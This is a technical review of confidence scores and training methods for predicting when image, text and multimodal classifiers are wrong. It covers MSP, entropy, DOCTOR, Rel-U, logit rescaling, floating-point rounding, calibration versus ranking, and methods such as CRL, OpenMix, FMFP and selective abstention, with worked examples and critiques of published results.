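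| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ |
| Top-two margin | largest $p_k$ minus second-largest $p_k$ (or the same with logits) |
| DOCTOR | $\sum_k p_k^2$ |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ |
| Energy | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ |
| Rel-U | $-\sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$ |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. DOCTOR's sum of squares is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the output agree. In Rel-U, $d_{ij}$ is an entry in a learned table that measures how strongly a split of probability between classes $i$ and $j$ suggests an error.

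With two classes, MSP, entropy, DOCTOR and both forms of the margin give the same ranking, because each depends only on the larger probability and rises with it. A clinic with a benign-or-malignant classifier would gain nothing by replacing MSP with entropy. The rankings can differ only with three or more classes.

A four-class network might give (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for one image, the split output, and (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) for another, the spread output.

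| Score | Split output | Spread output | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.55 | spread |
| Top-two margin | 0 | 0.40 | spread |
| Negative entropy | −0.69 | −1.18 | split |
| DOCTOR | 0.50 | 0.37 | split |

If the probabilities are accurate, the prediction is right 50% of the time for the split output and 55% of the time for the spread output, so MSP and the margin rank the two outputs correctly. Entropy and DOCTOR score the split output as more confident because it rules out two classes. Ruling them out gives information about the image, but it doesn't make the predicted class more likely to be correct.

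The margin gives the right order here partly by luck. For the outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), the margins are 0.05 and 0.20, so it ranks the 40% prediction above the 50% one. Of these scores, only MSP is guaranteed to give the right order when the probabilities are true. When they aren't, any of the others might do better, so they have to be tested.

### Maximum logit and energy

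The four-class table leaves out maximum logit and energy because they can't be computed from the probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the softmax outputs, but it raises both scores by 10. Both scores therefore depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

Energy has an awkward relationship with MSP:

$$\text{energy} = \max_k z_k - \ln(\text{MSP})$$

Among images with the same top logit, energy is higher when MSP is lower. The toy skin image with logits 2.0 and 0.5 has an energy of 2.20, while an image with benign and malignant tied at 2.0 has an energy of 2.69. High energy indicates strong combined evidence for the known classes, which is useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs but is little help in determining which of those classes is right.

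Energy has not outperformed MSP at predicting failures in the published comparisons, although *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes it as more informative because it draws on every logit. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure AUROC of 78.7% for energy and 86.9% for MSP with the same network. Maximum logit also did worse than MSP on this dataset. With a convolutional network, Jaeger and colleagues found an AURC (lower is better) of 0.088 for maximum logit, 0.077 for entropy and 0.070 for MSP.

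### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made MSP the standard baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers for images, text and speech, and measured how well MSP distinguished correct from incorrect predictions on each test set. The table shows results for six of their tasks, with the error rate as the chance level for AUPR-Error.

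| Task | Error rate | Failure AUROC | AUPR-Error | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | 48% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 43% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 82% | 36% | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 96% | 51% | 71% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 53% | 69% |

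The last column shows that MSP is a poor probability estimate. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 80%. Its confidence in most of its right answers was even higher, which is why the ranking works. Hendrycks and Gimpel also fed random noise to the digit classifier, which classified it as a digit with an average confidence of 91%. They attribute such values to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

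They presented MSP as a starting point for others to improve on. They also described a second method, based on how well a network could reconstruct its input, which did better on some tasks. Ten years later, MSP is still hard to beat on data similar to the training data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, recommend either MSP or the margin for such data.

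### DOCTOR and Rel-U

DOCTOR is one of the better-known attempts to improve on MSP. Granese and colleagues start, like Chow, from the true failure probability. Since nobody knows it, they bound it using the sum of squares $g = \sum_k p_k^2$:

$$1 - \sqrt{g} - \Delta \;\leq\; r(x) \;\leq\; 1 - g + \Delta$$

The term $\Delta$ grows with the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. If there is no gap, the bounds place the failure probability between 0.29 and 0.50 for the split output and between 0.39 and 0.63 for the spread output. The actual values are 0.50 and 0.45, respectively. Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds can't be used to tell which image is more likely to be misclassified, whereas MSP would give the exact failure probabilities in this case. The derivation therefore shows that $g$ is a reasonable stand-in for the failure probability, but not that it is better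 than MSP.

In Granese and colleagues' experiments, DOCTOR was at most slightly ahead of MSP on images when every method used only the softmax output. Its AUROC was 94.0% against 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% against 86.9% on CIFAR-100, and the two methods tied on two other image datasets. Some of the larger differences they report can't be real. Cattelan and Silva show that a second version of DOCTOR ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, so it should have the same AUROC, yet Granese and colleagues report 68.5% for it on CIFAR-10. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the original calculation tried too few thresholds. That could also explain the result on film reviews, where DOCTOR has 84.4% and MSP 83.7%, even though the two must rank inputs identically when there are only two classes.

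Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, object to a different feature of these scores: renaming the classes leaves them unchanged. An output of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the same MSP, entropy and DOCTOR score as one of 70% cat and 30% truck. But a CIFAR-10 network often mistakes dogs for cats, so the cat-dog output deserves more suspicion. Rel-U learns this from held-out images with known labels. For each pair of different classes, the table entry is

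$$d_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}[p_i p_j \mid \text{right}]\right)$$

and $d_{ii}$ is zero. An entry is large when the two classes tend to share the probability on failures and not on correct predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two averages. If the cat-dog entry were 1 and the cat-truck entry 0.1, the Rel-U scores of the two outputs would be −0.42 and −0.042. With every off-diagonal entry set to 1, Rel-U ranks inputs exactly as DOCTOR does.

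On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, Dadalto and colleagues report that the share of failures accepted at 95% recall was 32.7% with MSP, 21.5% with DOCTOR and 18.3% with Rel-U. This comparison favors DOCTOR and Rel-U because the researchers also tuned two adjustments for them. One rescales the logits, and the other slightly changes each image's pixels along the gradient of the score, which requires access to the inside of the network. Without either adjustment, the share was 31.1% for DOCTOR and 32.7% for Rel-U, about the same as for MSP, and DOCTOR was slightly ahead of Rel-U on all four CIFAR models.

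The only large difference was on ImageNet, where Rel-U accepted 51.7% of failures and DOCTOR accepted 76.0%. Rescaling the logits to improve calibration lowered DOCTOR's figure to 55.4% and raised Rel-U's slightly to 53.0%, so most of the gap came from badly scaled logits rather than the table of confusions. The idea behind Rel-U is sensible, but these experiments are little evidence that the table adds much.

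### Repairing the logits

Cattelan and Silva tested whether a simple adjustment to the logits can fix a classifier whose MSP ranks predictions badly. They used 84 ImageNet classifiers that others had trained. In one of the most striking cases, EfficientNet-V2-XL was accurate but had a failure AUROC of only 77.3%, and its selective risk never fell below 5%, however few predictions it accepted.

Their most effective repair subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the logits, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

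$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user usually chooses the exponent $p$ from the whole numbers up to 10 by trying each on held-out images with known labels. Consider two four-class images with logits (3, −1, −1, −1) and (6, 3, −4.5, −4.5), both of which already average zero. Their MSPs are 0.948 and 0.953, so MSP ranks the second image slightly higher. With $p = 4$ the repaired scores are 0.991 and 0.876, and the order reverses, because the second image's larger logits no longer raise its score and its strong runner-up lowers it.

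This repair raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's failure AUROC to 87.4% and let it accept 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate, without changing any of its classifications. The logit margin, which needs no tuning, reached 86.0%. But on VGG16, an older and less accurate network, MSP had an AUROC of 86.6%, which the repair lowered to 85.5% and the logit margin lowered to 84.8%. Across the 84 classifiers, the best repairs helped appreciably on 58, and nothing beat MSP on the other 26. Cattelan and Silva therefore advise using MSP when a repair brings no gain on the held-out images. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose $p$ on ImageNet.

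Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that needed repair were underconfident, although they had expected the repair to work by reducing overconfidence. Networks with very high MSPs tended to rank their answers well. A network can be underconfident because it leaves a little probability on every class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 998 unlikely classes at 0.0003 each would take up 30% of the total, and small variations in that 30% can disturb the ranking. In an EfficientNet-B3's MSP, the classes ranked 100th and below together counted about twice as much as the second-ranked class. In the repaired score they counted about 2% as much, because raising small centred logits to a power makes them negligible.

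Xia and colleagues traced one cause to label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with, say, 90% and spreads the rest over all the classes. They found that it lowers the top logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which leaves errors with relatively large top logits. Dividing by the overall size of the logits corrects for this. In a network without this distortion, large logits may indicate a correct answer, and dividing would discard that information, which would explain why it hurts some networks.

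The gains also carried over to corrupted images without further tuning. A ResNet-50 had 80.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.9% on images at the second of five corruption levels. On the corrupted images, accuracy among accepted predictions reached 80.8% at 52.3% coverage with MSP and at 58.6% coverage with the repaired score.

### When softmax rounds to one

MSP can also rank predictions badly because the computer rounds the softmax outputs. It usually stores them as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. When the top logit exceeds all the others by more than about 17, the largest output rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, a gap of 18 gives a probability of $1 - 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and a gap of 25 gives $1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The computer stores both as 1, so MSP can't rank one prediction above the other.

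Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and MSP's results got much worse. They then found that 32-bit numbers, the normal setting, also worsen the results. The table shows failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, was more accurate and gave higher confidences.

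| Precision | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.0% | 69.3% |
| 32-bit | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| 64-bit | 93.7% | 94.9% |

At 32 bits, rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's predictions and 1.5% of the convolutional network's. The transformer classified 98.8% of the test images correctly, leaving only about 124 errors to detect. Any error whose confidence score rounded to 1 tied with thousands of correct predictions.

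The nine-point difference is larger than most of the improvements that papers report for new scores. It also biases comparisons, because scores that don't pass through softmax, such as maximum logit, escape the rounding. A new method can thus appear to beat MSP on a vision transformer merely because the researchers computed MSP at the default precision. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant (temperature scaling). Another solution is to skip softmax and compute

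$$z_{\hat{y}} - \ln \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}} e^{z_k}$$

directly from the logits, which gives the same ranking as exact MSP and doesn't bunch up at 1.

### What the output leaves out

More careful arithmetic and better formulas can only recover information that is still in the logits. The toy skin images with features (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) have identical logits, so every score in this family gives them the same value. In a real ten-class network that computes its logits from 768 features, the features can change in at least 758 independent directions without affecting the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that MSP, maximum logit and energy all therefore fail to detect an unfamiliar image that happens to produce confident logits.

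*A Canary in the Neural Mine* calculates that MSP on a vision transformer with 768 features is insensitive to small changes in 767 of the 768 dimensions. This is correct but not specific to MSP, because any smooth score that reduces the features to a single number, including one based on distance, responds to small changes in only one direction at a time. The network also had 1,000 logits, enough in principle to preserve all 768 features. The more serious limitation is that two inputs with the same logits get the same score, however different their features are. Only a score with access to the features can separate them, but the paper reports that feature-based scores designed for OOD detection predict failures less well than MSP when used alone.

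## Calibration, ranking and training

Training the network differently can improve the score by making the logits rank answers better. Calibration takes less work. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its confidences until they match how often it is right. Researchers disagree about whether calibration helps failure prediction, partly because a score can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly.

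### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $t$, a share $t$ of the predictions with that confidence are right:

$$P(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid s(x) = t) = t$$

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, usually of equal width. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

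$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Suppose two classifiers each answer ten questions and get eight right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is 0, but its failure AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores tie. The second gives 0.99 to its eight right answers and 0.97 to its two wrong ones. Its mean confidence is 0.986 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.186. But its failure AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.98 would accept every right answer and no wrong one.

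ECE can even be zero when wrong predictions tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. For example, a classifier might make ten predictions with confidence 0.91, all correct, and ten with confidence 0.99, nine of them correct. With bins of width 0.1, all twenty fall in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. ECE is 0, but failure AUROC is 0.24, much worse than random. The classifier is miscalibrated, and the binning hides it. Under perfect calibration, accuracy rises with confidence, so failure AUROC can't fall below 0.5.

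Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, use a standard decomposition to explain what calibration leaves out. Let $c$ be the accuracy among all predictions with the same confidence $s$, and let $q$ be the true chance that this particular prediction is right. For squared error, the expected loss of the confidence score is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

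Suppose half of the first toy classifier's questions are easy, with a 100% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Its calibration loss is 0, and its grouping loss is 0.04 because it gives easy and hard questions the same score. Recalibrating that score cannot reduce the grouping loss. Scoring the easy questions 0.6 and the hard ones 1.0 would eliminate the grouping loss, but it would rank the questions backwards and produce a calibration loss of 0.16.

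### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a trained network. It divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user chooses $T$ on held-out images with known labels, usually by minimising cross-entropy. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The predicted class stays the same.

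Let $d_j$ be the distance by which class $j$'s logit trails the top logit. Then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

With two classes the sum has one term, so the image with the larger gap has the higher MSP at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore can't reorder a benign-or-malignant classifier's predictions, though it can break ties caused by rounding. With more classes, the order can change. Here are two inputs to a six-class network:

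| Input | Rival classes | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one is 1 behind, four are 30 behind | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| B | five are 3 behind | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Raising the temperature gives more probability to all five of B's rivals, while four of A's remain negligible. The ranking of the two inputs reverses at $T = 2/\ln 5$, or about 1.24.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar example with three classes. It argues that swaps are rare because two MSP curves cross only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because A and B cross at a single temperature but are in the opposite order at every temperature above it. A temperature of 1.24 is not unusual either. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures between 1.0 and 1.4 to ten networks trained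 with ordinary cross-entropy. Experiments are needed to determine how often temperature scaling changes the order and whether the changes help.

Other calibration methods can damage the ranking more. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so predictions with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 may end up tied. Vector scaling adjusts the logits of each class separately, which can reorder predictions and make the ranking better or worse. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), recommended vector scaling and a form of binning as ways to improve the ranking. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against both kinds of method, citing tests in which these methods lowered failure AUROC.

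### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot also explain why a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking accepts only correct predictions up to coverage $a$. At any higher coverage $c$, accuracy among accepted predictions is $a/c$. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this best possible accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage, and its average over all coverages is E-AURC. They prove an upper bound on the gap made up of five terms.

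| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Label noise | the error rate that even an ideal classifier would have on the accepted inputs |
| Model capacity | how much less accurate the classifier is than the ideal one on those inputs |
| Ranking error | the accuracy lost by accepting these inputs instead of the equally many that the classifier is most likely to get right |
| Sampling | chance variation, proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ test inputs and a limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$ |
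| Shift and implementation | changes in the data, incomplete training, ties and an imprecise threshold |

A made-up population of four equally large groups illustrates the first three terms.

| Group | Ideal classifier's chance of being right | Actual classifier's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |

The classifier is right on 70% of inputs, so a perfect ranking at 50% coverage would include only correct predictions. If it accepts groups 1 and 4 based on its score, accuracy is 55%, a gap of 0.45 from the perfect ranking. Label noise contributes 0.05. Model capacity contributes 0.40, because an ideal classifier would be right on 95% of the same inputs. Ranking error also contributes 0.40, because accepting groups 1 and 2 would have given 95% accuracy.

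The three terms sum to 0.85, almost twice the actual gap, because the mistakes on group 4 count under both capacity and ranking. At any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy, label noise and capacity alone equal the whole gap, apart from sampling error. The limit is valid, but Rabanser and Papernot go too far in calling it an error budget. It works better as a list of possible causes, where one fix can reduce several terms.

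The experiments changed one cause at a time. On CIFAR-100, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports the average gap and the ECE for three networks, ranging from a small convolutional network to a large residual one. Self-adaptive training, one of the four methods, gradually replaces uncertain training labels with the network's own predictions and adds an "abstain" class. The ensemble averages five networks.

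| Method | Small network: gap / ECE | ResNet-18: gap / ECE | WideResNet-50: gap / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but almost none of its gap, which is good evidence that the two are separate problems. The ensemble reduced the gap on all three networks, although it also changes the classifier's answers, so better ranking may not be the only reason.

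The same objection applies to the results on capacity. Rabanser and Papernot tested two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, on multiple-choice questions. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters lowered E-AURC from 0.114 to 0.091 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and from 0.107 to 0.082 on the exam questions of MMLU. But E-AURC depends on accuracy, which rose from 56% to 69% on ARC-Challenge and from 60% to 75% on MMLU. At accuracy $a$, random scores have an E-AURC of about $-a \ln a$, which on ARC-Challenge is 0.324 for the smaller model and 0.257 for the larger. Both models' E-AURC is therefore 35% of the random value. On MMLU, it is 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. Relative to chance, the larger model's MSP ranks its answers no better than the smaller model's does.

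To study label noise, they split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller Gemma model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random confidence scores have an average E-AURC of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so MSP was not much better than guessing on the noisiest quarter. But those questions may also be harder, so the difference may not be due to noisy labels alone.

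The test of distribution shift used corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The average gap grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 under the most severe corruption.

They also trained a small network on the penultimate-layer features to predict the classifier's errors, to check whether the networks contained ranking information that MSP misses. The small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence hardly grew during training on CIFAR-10, but it grew substantially on CIFAR-100, with or without temperature scaling. The small network added little to ensembles.

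### Why calibration methods can hurt

Zhu and colleagues found that popular calibration methods often make failure prediction worse, while the study of 523 ImageNet classifiers found that temperature scaling could improve it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiments came from methods that change how the network is trained, whereas temperature scaling is applied after training.

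Their tests of temperature scaling covered three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperature on held-out images lowered failure AUROC in all six cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even when they fitted it on the test images, which no real user could do, failure AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points, so there was almost nothing to gain on these networks.

ImageNet classifiers offer more room for improvement because those with poor rankings tend to be underconfident, as Cattelan and Silva found. A temperature below 1 shrinks the many small probabilities that disturb their ranking. On very confident networks, a temperature above 1 can help by preventing rounding from creating ties. In both cases, it is sensible to choose $T$ by its effect on AURC or failure AUROC on held-out images, and to keep $T=1$ if nothing improves. Choosing $T$ to minimise calibration error may give the wrong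 temperature for ranking.

The training-time methods that Zhu and colleagues tested reduce overconfidence in different ways. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target below 100% for the correct class. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 3$, an image at $p = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.125 and one at $p = 0.9$ gets 0.001, so training does little to raise confidence on easy images.

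All three methods limit the confidence of correct predictions. Zhu and colleagues argue that this erases information about which images are easy, and show that the average confidence of correct predictions falls during such training. The table gives the failure AUROCs they report, in percent, for these methods and for others designed to improve the ranking. Each set of three numbers is for ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet, in that order, averaged over three training runs.

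| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1 / 93.1 / 93.1 | 84.9 / 88.5 / 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 81.4 / 83.6 / 82.8 | 82.4 / 86.8 / 85.5 |
| Mixup | 86.2 / 90.8 / 89.9 | 84.6 / 87.6 / 86.1 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 / 92.2 / 92.7 | 84.6 / 87.7 / 86.1 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 93.6 / 94.4 / 93.7 | 86.6 / 89.0 / 87.0 |
| OpenMix | 92.1 / 94.8 / 93.4 | 85.8 / 89.1 / 87.5 |
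| FMFP (flat minima) | 94.1 / 95.7 / 94.8 | 87.4 / 89.9 / 87.8 |

The case against label smoothing is strong. It worsened results by about nine or ten points on CIFAR-10, and it made the ranking worse on every network. These results are for MSP, though, and if Xia and colleagues' explanation of the damage is right, rescaling the logits can undo part of it.

The evidence that focal loss harms failure ranking is weak. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, it cut calibration error from 15.0% to 5.7% and lowered failure AUROC by only 0.3 points, which is better described as no effect on ranking than as harm.

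Mixup's effect depends on the metric. On CIFAR-100 it slightly lowered failure AUROC but raised ResNet110's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.1%. Using those figures in the AUGRC formula gives 0.065 for standard training and 0.060 for mixup, so the complete system improved, as it did for the other two networks. On CIFAR-10 the loss of ranking quality outweighed the small gain in accuracy. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* reports that mixup improved AURC on two video datasets and worsened it on two others. Checking AURC or AUGRC on one's own data is therefore worthwhile before using mixup for its accuracy.

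### Correctness ranking loss and OpenMix

The correctness ranking loss (CRL) trains the ranking directly. Most networks eventually classify nearly all their training images correctly, so the final labels of right and wrong contain little information. CRL instead records how often the network has classified each image correctly over the course of training. For two images with correctness rates $c_i > c_j$ and confidences $s_i$ and $s_j$, it adds the penalty

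$$\max\left(0,\; (c_i - c_j) - (s_i - s_j)\right)$$

If the network classified one image correctly in 90% of past epochs and another in 50%, its confidence should be at least 0.40 higher for the first. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 differ by only 0.10, so the penalty is the remaining 0.30. The method assumes that images the network learned late or kept forgetting resemble the test images it will get wrong.

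CRL improved failure AUROC by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, but it slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. With DenseNet, the lower accuracy cancelled the benefit, and AURC was 0.0057 with or without CRL.

CRL was less reliable when some classes were rare. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, adding CRL to each of three methods designed for unbalanced data worsened AURC. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network learns rare classes poorly, so it gives low confidence even to its correct predictions on them. This matters in a clinic, where the rare classes may be the dangerous conditions.

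OpenMix adds a "none of these" class and blends each training image with an image from outside the known classes. It divides the label between the true class and the added class in the same proportions, so the network trains on examples for which intermediate confidence is correct. An older method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions on unblended outside images. This can teach it to separate known from unknown classes without teaching it to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the method lowered failure AUROC in all six comparisons.

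OpenMix improved both failure AUROC and accuracy on every network. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.2% and AURC fell from 0.0048 to 0.0023. However, OpenMix needs a large collection of suitable outside images, which may be hard to obtain for medical scans.

### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues noticed that failure AUROC can fall late in training even as accuracy keeps rising. Stopping earlier would preserve the ranking but leave accuracy lower. Their method, FMFP (flat minima for failure prediction), is designed to preserve both by searching for network weights $\theta$ at which small changes barely affect the training loss $L$.

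FMFP combines two existing techniques. The first, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

$$\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \nabla L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

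Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The second, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averages the network's weights from several points late in training. In the CIFAR experiments, FMFP started from a network at epoch 120 of a 200-epoch schedule.

The argument for FMFP is that a right answer that stays the same when the weights change must have a wide margin over the other classes, whereas a wrong answer should lie near a boundary and have low confidence. This is plausible but incomplete, since a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence and keep giving it when the weights change. Zhu and colleagues also cite a theorem that links flatness to lower error on new data, but it doesn't concern the ranking of errors. Averaging weights resembles averaging the predictions of several networks, which could explain much of the benefit.

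The measurements are more convincing than the theory. FMFP had the best failure AUROC of the methods in the table on every network. It raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 94.1%, a gain far larger than the variation between training runs, with almost no change in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same network's AUGRC fell from 0.065 to 0.053, and about half of that improvement came from higher accuracy. Combining the two techniques isn't always necessary, since SAM alone had a slightly better AUROC and AURC than FMFP with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10.

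The gains also held on corrupted images. Across 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, ResNet110's failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 79.9% with standard training, 82.6% with CRL and 85.2% with FMFP. On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, FMFP improved both AURC and accuracy, which CRL had not done. These results come from FMFP's inventors, but the method is a reasonable first choice for someone who can retrain a classifier, because it needs no outside images and no extra computation when the network is in use.

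SURE, a training recipe from 2024, combines CRL, SAM, SWA and a variant of mixup. It also replaces the last layer with one that compares features by the angle between them. A later version, SURE+, also targets inputs from outside the training distribution.

### Training the classifier to abstain

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers make abstention part of training. SelectiveNet adds a second output, the selection head, which accepts or rejects each input. Its loss is the average error on accepted inputs plus a penalty if coverage falls below a target such as 80%. Training can then focus on the inputs the network will accept. Changing the target normally requires retraining.

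Deep Gamblers treats classification as a bet. It adds an abstain output with probability $p_0$ and uses the loss

$$-\ln\left(p_y + \frac{p_0}{o}\right)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $o$ is a payoff chosen in advance. Probability placed on abstaining always counts, but only at $1/o$ of its value. With a payoff of 2, the lowest expected loss comes from abstaining completely whenever no class has more than a 50% chance of being right. At test time, the system rejects the inputs with the highest $p_0$.

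Both designs produce a dedicated score for rejection, but *Towards Better Selective Classification* reports better results when the accept-or-reject decision uses the ordinary classification scores instead of the selection head or the abstain output. It attributes the gains of such methods to the better classifiers they produce. If so, someone who trains with one of these losses should still compare its rejection score with MSP from the same network, because a comparison with a separately trained network doesn't show whether the score or the training helped.

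### AURC as a training loss

Another approach is to train on the evaluation metric. An error count has no useful gradient, so an AURC loss uses cross-entropy instead, multiplying each training image's cross-entropy by the weight that AURC gives to the image's confidence rank.

Zhou and colleagues object that the weights become very large for the most confident predictions, whose exact order often means little. In their loss, the weight stops rising once confidence passes a chosen threshold. If 80% of predictions fall below it, an image at the 10th percentile of confidence gets a weight of 0.13, one at the median gets 0.87, and everything above the 80th percentile gets 2.01. They estimate the percentiles from smoothed bins to avoid sorting the images at every step.

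They designed the loss to improve calibration and evaluated it on calibration. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet50, ECE fell from 7.2% with cross-entropy to 2.4% with this loss, and accuracy was about the same. On CIFAR-10, the loss reduced accuracy on all four networks. ResNet50's error rate rose from 5.5% to 7.5%, which is a large increase given that temperature scaling improves calibration without reducing accuracy. The uncapped AURC loss also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both losses probably reduce accuracy because they give little weight to the images the network is least confident about, which are often the ones it still needs to learn.

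These experiments therefore do not show whether an AURC loss improves failure prediction. The results for label smoothing and temperature scaling show that lower calibration error is not evidence of better failure prediction.

### Adaptive Confidence Regularization

Some classifiers combine several kinds of input, such as video frames and optical flow (a record of the motion between frames). The network can also make a prediction from each input separately, and comparing these with the combined prediction gives another clue to errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (ACR) is based on the observation that the combined prediction is sometimes less confident than one of the separate predictions. On four action-recognition datasets, this happened markedly more often when the combined prediction was wrong.

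ACR adds a penalty for such drops. With separate confidences $s_1$ and $s_2$ and combined confidence $s$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, s_1 - s) + \max(0, s_2 - s)\right]$$

If the separate confidences are 0.9 and 0.6 and the combined confidence is 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The network can reduce the penalty by lowering the confidence of an overconfident separate prediction, as intended, or by raising the combined confidence. A higher combined confidence on a wrong answer would make the error harder to detect, so the penalty could remove the warning sign it was based on.

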